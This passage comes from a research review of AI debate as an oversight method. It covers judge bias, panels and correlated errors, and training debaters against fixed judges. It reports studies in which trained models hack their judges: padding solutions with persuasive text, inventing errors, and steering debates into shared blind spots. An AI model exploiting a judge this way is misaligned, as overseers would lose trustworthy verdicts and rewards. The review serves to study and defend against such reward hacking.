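The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% of them with the altered style. The four kinds of alteration individually moved verdicts by 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none of these shifts was statistically significant. The kind with the largest shift also gave the altered side an extra supporting reason, so content may explain part of that shift.

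The researchers also selected debates that were likely to show an effect. They had six language models judge each altered debate and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Ordinary differences in style may therefore matter less than 8.6 points. On the other hand, nobody had trained these debaters to find what works on a particular judge.

Speaking order may have mattered more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the researchers kept the order fixed within each story, so that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The difference in accuracy may therefore have arisen because one pair of stories was easier.

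If the two pairs had similar numbers of judges, as planned, overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than guessing. Missing facts could explain the low accuracy, since the judges knew only what the debaters told them about the story. But the effect of style is hard to explain that way, because the plain and altered debates drew on almost the same evidence.

When asked after giving their verdicts, 88 participants correctly identified the altered side. They had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have made them less likely to be swayed by it, but some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

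Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The researchers suggest that checklists might direct judges towards such evidence. Checklists are worth testing, but the people who focused on physical evidence may already have been more careful readers.

### Judges who start with a false belief

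Carro and colleagues studied the bias that judges bring to a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, and balanced the groups of judges so that about half began with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept a false statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

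People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The study's 507 human judgments are spread over five experiments. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. If the debate had only made all 92 forget their beliefs and guess at random, about 46 would have been right on average, and 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. So about half of the gain only raised the group to the accuracy expected from guessing. The result is good evidence that a debate can make people doubt a false belief, but weaker evidence that it leads them to the truth.

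Judges were more often right when they were confident. When Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who had read debates before joining a panel, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. Among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% of the verdicts were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75%, and only 28% of the verdicts met it.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

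Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. Most of their model judges probably knew the relevant facts from training, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges could not have known the contents of a story hidden from them.

The researchers also instructed some models to hold a true or false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before debates and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. These models could mostly answer the questions correctly without the planted belief, so they did not lack the facts. But the researchers had told them both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they met strong reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

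### Prior beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a similar experiment with 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether claims were true, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

Judges who held the mainstream view were not much less likely than sceptics to be wrong about particular claims. For example, a person who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. In consultancies, the mainstream group's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, while the sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%.

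In consultancies, where a single consultant advises the judge, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and judges who had started with the wrong one then switched 75% of the time. When the consultant faced an opponent, mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% in consultancies.

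This experiment doesn't show whether judges lacked facts or weighed them poorly. The debaters cited reference sources, so a judge who changed sides may have learned something new or reconsidered what they already knew.

The two studies found opposite effects from giving beliefs to model judges. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it a persona based on a human participant and told the debaters about it. Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models, which scored between 79% and 96% after debates without a planted belief, and between 51% and 61% with one.

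Carro and colleagues attribute this to how strongly a planted belief overrides a model's knowledge. The design of their questions probably contributed, since they wrote each false general belief to imply the false statement. A persona's opinion about vaccines often wouldn't settle a particular claim about COVID-19.

### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people access to outside sources, which most debate judges lack. They paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. The researchers told participants that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

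GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, the participants were right on about 74%, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

Half of the participants received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had also written. In the Lojban example, the list included the meanings of the two competing verbs. Experts thought that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one item on its list would probably be useful for a non-expert to look up. But participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, which is not a significant difference.

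This is the most direct evidence here on whether access corrects a judge's bias, and it is discouraging. But participants may have failed to find the relevant information rather than misread it. The researchers had written or modified the questions so that people couldn't find the answers by searching for the exact wording, and someone without legal training may search for 20 minutes without finding the relevant rule. Participants also heard nobody argue against GPT-4. An opponent's objection to a particular step would have given them a better idea of what to search for.

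An earlier experiment in the same paper did include arguments for both sides. Its 192 participants could question GPT-3.5 but could not use the web, and half of them first read the model's arguments for each answer. Those who read the arguments gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 75%. On questions the model got wrong, however, participants who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate than those who had not.

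### Why these studies disagree

Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing both sides, but the other two studies found that debate helped people. The results differ partly because the AI was wrong more often in some studies than in others.

The same benefit from seeing both sides can look large in one study and disappear in another, depending on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose seeing both sides raises a judge's accuracy by 16 points on questions the AI answers incorrectly and makes no difference on the rest. Overall accuracy then rises by 8 points if the AI is wrong half the time, and by less than one point if it is wrong 5% of the time. If it is wrong a quarter of the time, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rises by 4 points, which is the difference they measured but could not distinguish from chance.

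The judges also differed in what they knew about the AI's own answer. Recchia and colleagues showed people that answer, or let them ask for it, and told them that it was usually right, which gave them a good reason to defer. In the other two studies, copies of one model defended assigned answers, so the judge couldn't tell which answer the model itself preferred. A developer who trains systems through debate can hide the model's preference in this way, but a person checking an answer that a chatbot has just given them has already seen it.

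People can do well in such experiments without being good at judging AI. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the more hopeful 2022 experiment, in which people worked with an unreliable chatbot, and found that some of the participants' success probably came from knowledge the model lacked. On general-knowledge questions, participants who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. A simple rule of deferring to the chatbot only when you don't know the answer could explain much of the gain, but that rule becomes less useful as models learn more.

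### Random and systematic error

A judge can make many mistakes without ruining a debate if the mistakes are random. Suppose that each person has a 65% chance of judging some step correctly, independently of the others. A majority of 101 people will then be right about 99.9% of the time. But if a common misconception gives each person a 65% chance of getting the step wrong, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time, and adding more people will make a wrong majority even more likely.

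The same is true of rewards. Random mistakes make training noisier and slower, but they tend to cancel out over many debates. A systematic mistake rewards the same bad argument every time, so training produces more of it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, prior beliefs, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error, none of which a better search engine would remove.

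Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explains where human bias enters the theory of debate. In the complexity models, debate replaces a long procedure that consults people many times, and whose result has to be safe even though people make mistakes. The procedure can handle random mistakes by repeating its questions, but if the mistakes are systematic, it has to reach the answer through different questions that people answer correctly.

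Irving names systematic human error as a weak point in the safety case for debate that he sketched with Buhl, Pfau and Hilton in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Part of theirs is that a system that does well in debates will be mostly honest. That claim fails if the judge's mistakes reliably favour dishonest arguments.

Irving proposes a weaker assumption about the judge: people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. The protocol then lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, replace the human answers with whatever he likes on up to a share ε of all questions. Alice wins only if her argument survives these replacements, so one that rests on 50 of 99 papers would fail, as it does under Li and colleagues' rules.

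Bob could not list in advance every question whose answer he would reject, so Irving uses a copy of Bob saved at the start, as in cross-examination, to decide which answers to reject. The protocol tests this copy on a random sample of questions to make sure that it doesn't reject too many answers.

The harder problem is deciding which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. People may be wrong about one in a thousand of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards unusual questions that people mostly get wrong. A developer can see which questions the debates lead to, but still has to assume that people answer them well.

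In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. Irving replied that a larger team with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly, though he admitted this option was not amazing. This second method would base ε on whether the system still makes useful progress, with no guarantee that people's real error rate is below it.

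Wei Dai's other objection seems more serious. If Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the main question, he can use his rejections on the few answers that matter to it. A claim might depend on the human answers to only a dozen of the millions of possible questions. Bob could replace all twelve and stay far below his limit, so Alice would lose even if every answer had been right.

### When a majority is better than one judge

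Courts often use several judges or a jury to guard against individual error. Suppose three independent judges are each right 65% of the time. All three are right 27.5% of the time and exactly two are right 44.4% of the time, so the majority is right about 72% of the time. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time. Adding more independent judges moves the majority's accuracy toward 100% in the first case and toward 0% in the second.

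In a February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposed using juries of people to judge AI debates. Voudouris argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If the jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop the argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues describe as an urgent call for solutions.

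A panel can raise average accuracy and still make a blind spot worse. For example, each judge might be right 80% of the time on seven questions out of ten and 30% of the time on the other three, where people tend to share a misconception, for an average of 65%. Apart from this shared tendency, the judges vote independently.

| Panel | Ordinary questions | Questions in the blind spot | All questions |
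|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Three judges | 90% | 22% | 69% |
| 101 judges | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 70% |

If every question were like the average one, a panel of 101 judges would almost never be wrong. Here the panel gains only five points. A debater who can steer the argument into the blind spot will beat the panel almost every time, whereas a single judge would still be right in 30% of those debates.

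People may well share blind spots about AI. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems but fail in unintuitive ways. If a dozen jurors all expect an expert to get the easy parts right, they may all fail to check the same easy part.

### Voting and discussion in practice

Carro and colleagues tried both voting and discussion, with people and with models. In weighted voting, the votes of more confident judges counted for more. The table shows accuracy at each stage.

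| Panel and method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| People, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| People, discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two models, discussion | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from varied models, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

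The voting rows give the accuracy of group decisions, and the discussion rows give the accuracy of individual judges.

Voting produced the largest gains among people, nearly 20 points, but most of that came from the debate. The researchers calculated the votes from the answers of people in the other experiments, who were individually right 61.3% of the time after a debate. A majority vote therefore added about one point and a weighted vote about four. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 67% of the time. The voting figures are consistent with only 72 group decisions, too few to tell whether voting added anything.

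Panels of people were about as accurate after discussing for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator as they were before. When two models argued for opposite answers with one person, accuracy improved slightly, but the improvement could easily be due to chance.

The model panels' accuracy was close to 50% partly by design, because half of the panels had a majority of judges with a planted true belief and half had a majority with a planted false one. How often judges changed their minds is more informative. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two after the debate switched sides during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Lone dissenters who had been right switched more often than those who had been wrong (26% versus 18%), although they had started out more confident.

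Requiring the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a well-informed majority abandoned correct answers during the discussion. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Discussion worked better when the seven judges came from five models and had different personas. They gained six points, and judges in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer (28%) than a right one (11%). With three varied judges, the benefit was not clear. The researchers changed the models and personas together, so they can't say which mattered, and they did not test voting in varied panels. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference under any method.

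### Models that make the same mistakes

The models in a seemingly varied panel can still make the same errors. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models on marking answers to mathematics, science and general-reasoning questions as right or wrong. They formed all ten possible three-model juries from the best five models. The juries were right between 88.8% and 89.6% of the time, while the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time.

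A majority vote of three independent judges, each with 89% accuracy, would be right about 97% of the time. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the top judges share most of their mistakes. Some of these may be marking errors, since software decided which answers were correct and would sometimes have misread a number or formula, which would have marked all the good judges wrong together. The judges also had the reference answers, so missing information can explain little of the error, and their task was much easier than judging a debate.

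*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures the overlap directly, on a scale where 0 means that judges' errors are independent and 1 means that they always err together. Juries made of copies of one Qwen3 model scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on a test called LLMBar. Juries of MiniMax models scored between 0.66 and 0.71. For *K* judges with error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

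*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ).

Seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent judges, and seven with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3. Combining models from different families did not make their errors independent.

Using a better judge helps more reliably than using several similar ones, though it doesn't remove bias. In the same study, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict 32% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, while MiniMax models did so 12% to 15% of the time.

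*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines cases where one judge, Jev, confidently disagreed with the official label. For 83 of these apparent errors, three stronger language models also gave verdicts. Their median verdict matched Jev's 82 times and the official label once. Such consistent disagreement with the labels may mean that some of them are wrong. If most of the labels are right, though, adding the three models gave almost no protection against the errors for which another opinion was most needed.

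*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect this. AI systems may share weights, training data and training methods, so their outputs may be more alike than those of different people. Optimisation also concentrates their remaining mistakes among the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

One remedy is to choose judges who make different mistakes. As Laddha and colleagues note, this requires knowing which verdicts are wrong, and nobody knows this when the panel is in use. A developer can measure how often judges make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. But judges who err independently on those questions may still make the same mistakes on the harder ones that debate is meant for.

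## What happens to a judge when debaters are trained against it

Training debaters against a judge makes the arguments it rewards more common, including those that win only because the judge makes a mistake. The judge's error rate on a fixed set of debates may therefore differ from its error rate on the debates that training produces.

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict in 98 of 100 debates. In the other two, Alice presents a wrong answer in a misleading way that this judge always accepts. Her ordinary answers are right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts the right ones and rejects the rest. If each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it, the misleading kind grows from 2% of her answers to 42% after ten rounds and 96% after twenty. The same judge is then wrong in 96% of debates.

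Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will expose its flaws, however intelligent the source is. In every setup they tried, a single model trained on another model's verdicts learned to hack the judge. In a debate, an opponent might prevent this by pointing out what is wrong with the answers that fool the judge, but the opponent trains against the same judge and can learn to fool it too.

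### Alice with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported the clearest test so far. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution and decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, the judge also read Bob's criticism. A third version used the answer key to reward Alice, to show roughly what a perfect judge would achieve. The other two versions used the key only for measurement.

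They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. In this invented example, Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after she learns to hack the judge:

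| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Judge's MCC | 0.64 | 0.29 |

Alice's rewards rose in the baseline, but MCC fell steadily, which Kenton and colleagues count as reward hacking. Someone who saw only the rewards would think she had improved a great deal, but she had learned to fill her solutions with text that swayed the judge without improving the mathematics. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

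The judge's MCC held up for much longer with Bob present. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, whereas it declined without Bob. This matters more than the gain because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

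The timing is harder to interpret, because some of the delay in hacking may have come from Alice changing more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show what a lower learning rate would have done without Bob. The estimated 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is also too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because the estimate treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

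Alice's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than her mathematical skill did. Training on a fifth of the problems hurt her performance on new ones much more when the answer key determined her reward than it hurt her ability to win the judge's approval in the baseline. The researchers suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect Alice's behaviour on many others.

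Two other attempts to help the judge failed. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than in the baseline. Making Alice write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered her peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

### Keeping Bob from winning too easily

Bob had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when the judge rejected them. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. A version of Bob instructed to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way.

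Some of Bob's criticisms identified steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. Others were quibbles or attempts to sway the judge by emphasis. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of his criticism, Bob wrote more and more, won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited his criticism to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, but left his private reasoning unlimited. All three limits worked, although Bob became more aggressive at 150 words.

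A limit of 100 words may be enough to point out a wrong sum but not to explain a subtle error in a long proof. Kenton and colleagues recognise this drawback, and expect debate training to lead to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the debaters. Their judge was therefore reliable partly because they limited how much it had to read.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Alice hacked this judge faster than the normal one. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice answer him helped more, bringing her accuracy close to what it had been against the normal judge with Bob but no rebuttal. The extra round didn't help the normal judge.

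The rebuttal helped even though, against the weakened judge, Bob often made up mistakes and Alice replied with accusations and emphasis of her own. After hearing both, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. This is some evidence that another round can make up for a judge's limited ability, at least when the judge can see the whole problem.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak, and she learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. When the researchers told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him, though Alice's accuracy still improved about as much. They call this a mild stress test, since an instruction is easier to train away than a learned habit of deception.

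Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest Bob because they keep only Alice's opening solution after training. If Bob's false accusations force her to write solutions that leave no room for doubt, the protocol still works. This reasoning doesn't apply when someone relies on the judge's verdict or reads Bob's criticism to learn what is wrong.

### Finding a flaw without finding the answer

Perhaps Bob bluffed because he couldn't tell which solutions were wrong. To test this, the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

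So it was easier for Bob to learn to recognise the truth than to learn to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too resistant to changing its initial judgment, but they did not investigate further. In either case, a more knowledgeable critic alone would not have solved the problem.

The rules also gave the judge a harder task than the theory of debate does. It had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right rather than whether her reasoning was sound. Suppose Alice says that 16/64 equals 1/4 because she can cancel the sixes, and Bob correctly objects that canceling digits is not a valid step. In the theoretical protocols, exposing the false step would settle the debate. Under these rules, a judge who accepts Bob's objection still has to work out whether 16/64 equals 1/4, which it does.

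For a competition problem, the judge has to solve the whole problem itself, because it can't rely on Alice's answer once her reasoning has failed, and Bob may not have offered another. Judging the reasoning instead would avoid this work, but it would also penalise right answers with flawed explanations. Kenton and colleagues note that having to derive the answer independently removes some of the advantage that theorists hoped for. The judge also has to investigate here even though the debaters have left nothing it needs out of the transcript.

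### Higher accuracy with a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which Alice's accuracy rose but Bob's exploitation of the judge got worse. That team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder questions in the MATH dataset, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Alice's final accuracy was between her accuracy without a critic and her accuracy when the true answers determined her reward. When both players spoke twice, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps.

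The judge started rejecting correct solutions after Bob, the debater who always spoke last, learned to condemn every solution harshly. A judge as strong as the debaters also started rejecting correct solutions, but more gradually.

Alice could keep improving because the training method compared several of her attempts at the same problem and rewarded those that did better than average. Suppose Bob's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 20%, and of wrong answers from 30% to 5%. The judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so Alice still learns to produce them. If it accepted 90% of both, she would learn nothing about which were right. A judge that has become too harsh can therefore be more useful for training than one would expect from its accuracy.

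The two experiments differed in several ways. The Qwen team allowed at most 768 tokens (word fragments) for each piece of private reasoning and 768 for each visible turn. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the team set this limit because its model could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the model's parameters. They also restricted Bob's criticism much more tightly. This last difference may explain much of the difference in results, because their own Bob dominated the game when they let him write freely. The Qwen result comes from one random seed, and the Qwen team had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic.

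*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that when debaters are trained on a judge's feedback, small errors in that feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately. It also shows that training two opponents can work less well than training two systems to cooperate.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Training debaters is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to estimate its effects. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker model scored the resulting debates. Choosing Alice's highest-scoring solution out of ten or twenty imitates some of the pressure training would put on her, and choosing Bob's most damaging criticism does the same for him.

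The tests covered 28 problems in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Without Bob, choosing the programs the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. On the puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding Bob reduced the overfitting on programs and proofs. Alice's reply helped further on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs, where letting her think for longer worked better than debate.

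Choosing Bob's strongest criticism instead of a typical one made almost no difference. A follow-up analysis found that most of the benefit from extra criticisms came from averaging the judge's scores over them. This seems to conflict with the training experiments of Kenton and colleagues, in which preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. The difference may arise because long training gives Alice much more opportunity to discover what a fixed Bob overlooks than picking the best of her twenty attempts does. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger Bob may matter only once Alice has begun to exploit the ordinary one. Elasky and colleagues found that even without training, a critic needs some advantage over the judge.

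One of the published criticisms shows how a judge can reward a false claim while reaching the right verdict. Alice's program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. Her formula, *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), matched the sample answer but was wrong in general. For two arms of length one, it wrongly gives 6.

A weak version of Bob calculated that 6 was right, and the judge gave Alice a 59% chance of being correct. When a stronger version said the answer was 4, the judge lowered her chance to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. Bob was right that the formula failed on this case, but the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, the second returns to the middle, and reaching the other end takes three more steps on average. The judge could reply only "yes" or "no" and showed no working.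 If this had been training, Bob would have earned full reward for a false calculation. A judge able to run a short simulation could have found the correct number.

### Is it the judge or the gap?

Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether the gap in ability between judge and model matters, or only the judge's ability. In the October study, Wang trained two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters gave the rewards, in 12 combinations of model and judge. The models did not debate, and the judges saw no reference answers.

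Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start, then measured the share of wrong answers it had newly come to accept:

fooled fraction = (current rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate).

For example, one judge went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%, which gives a fooled fraction of 0.37.

In the main comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap determined how long a judge lasts. That judge had 3 billion parameters and was paired with a 0.5-billion model, and its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps. A 7-billion judge paired with a 1.5-billion model lasted about 90 steps. The final fooled fraction was 0.82 for the smaller judge and 0.41 for the larger one.

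Across all 12 combinations, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69). Size alone was a poor predictor, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families ended between 0.37 and 0.85. Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve the problems about as well as that model. The study therefore provides little evidence about the situation debate is meant for, in which the judge is clearly weaker.

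Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers. One of these was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A calculator would have caught that error, but Wang examined 40 accepted wrong answers for each of three judges and found such slips in only 9 to 12 of each 40. Many of the others set the problem up wrongly but did the arithmetic correctly, so a calculator would not have caught the error.

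### Training the judge instead

A developer could try to change the habits that debaters exploit in a judge. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt, in which the judge learned from questions with known answers while the debaters trained against it. Arnesen and colleagues, whose own judge had learned from human verdicts, report that this attempt did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

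A 2026 version of the 2018 pixel experiment shows more clearly what training a judge can do. The judge saw four of the 36 cells that made up a small image. In consultancy, one player named what the image showed and chose all four cells, while in debate an opponent chose two of them. A computer searched for the players' best moves against the judge.

The first judge had learned from random cells and then stayed fixed. As the consultant got better at choosing cells, accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Accuracy with debate stayed roughly level, but it was never more than three points better than averaging the judge's opinion over random selections of cells. The opponent seems mainly to have stopped the first player from finding the rare selections that fooled the judge.

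They then trained new judges on the cells that the players actually chose, with the true answer given after each game. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see the first player's claim, the player's answer was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 93.4% to 94.1% of the time in two-turn debates, so debate no longer had an advantage. The trained judges nearly always accepted the first player's claim, but they had also learned to give false claims lower scores when the visible cells exposed them, so telling the truth was usually the player's best move.

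When the judge couldn't see the claim, knowing the rules helped it. In one two-turn version, a judge that knew which player had revealed each cell was right 92% of the time, compared with 87% for one that saw the same cells in shuffled order. A judge can evidently learn to interpret evidence differently when it knows that an opponent chose it.

These judges were tiny image classifiers, and the players searched for moves instead of learning to argue. The training also needed the true answer for every image, which a developer won't have for the questions that debate is meant to settle. A judge could train on questions with known answers and then move to harder ones, but nobody knows how well what it learned would carry over. Training also doesn't guarantee a robust judge. Wang cites Huang and colleagues, who found that more accurate mathematics verifiers still got hacked, especially after fine-tuning.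 Wang also cites a project that had more success training a judge to resist one narrow kind of attack.

Training might teach a judge to distrust Bob when he is emphatic and gives no evidence, but it can't teach the judge this month's passport processing times. A search engine can supply those, but the judge still has to weigh what it finds correctly, which the judges in the fictional-continent experiment often failed to do. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines training and tool use, though not in debate. It trains a judge to run code up to three times before a verdict, withholds part of the reward if the code fails, and discourages using code on questions about safety or general helpfulness.

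No published experiment that trained debaters appears to have given the judge a search engine, a calculator or the ability to run code. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, neither the players nor the judge had any tools. The judges in the best-of-many and school mathematics studies gave one-word verdicts.

Outside debate, judges that look for their own evidence have already provided training rewards. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks on a computer. Their judge read a summary of what the model had done and could then, up to eight times, pick a screenshot and ask a question about it. On new tasks, models trained on its verdicts had an average success rate 3.3 percentage points higher than models trained on the usual hand-written rules. The judge could look for evidence that nobody had pointed out, but only in the record of the task.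 Wan and colleagues also describe two judges that inspect the live computer after the model has finished, one of which has provided training rewards.

Neither kind of judge faced a Bob trained to mislead it. A debater trained this way might learn to tell the truth about whatever the judge can look up and make false claims only about what the judge can't.
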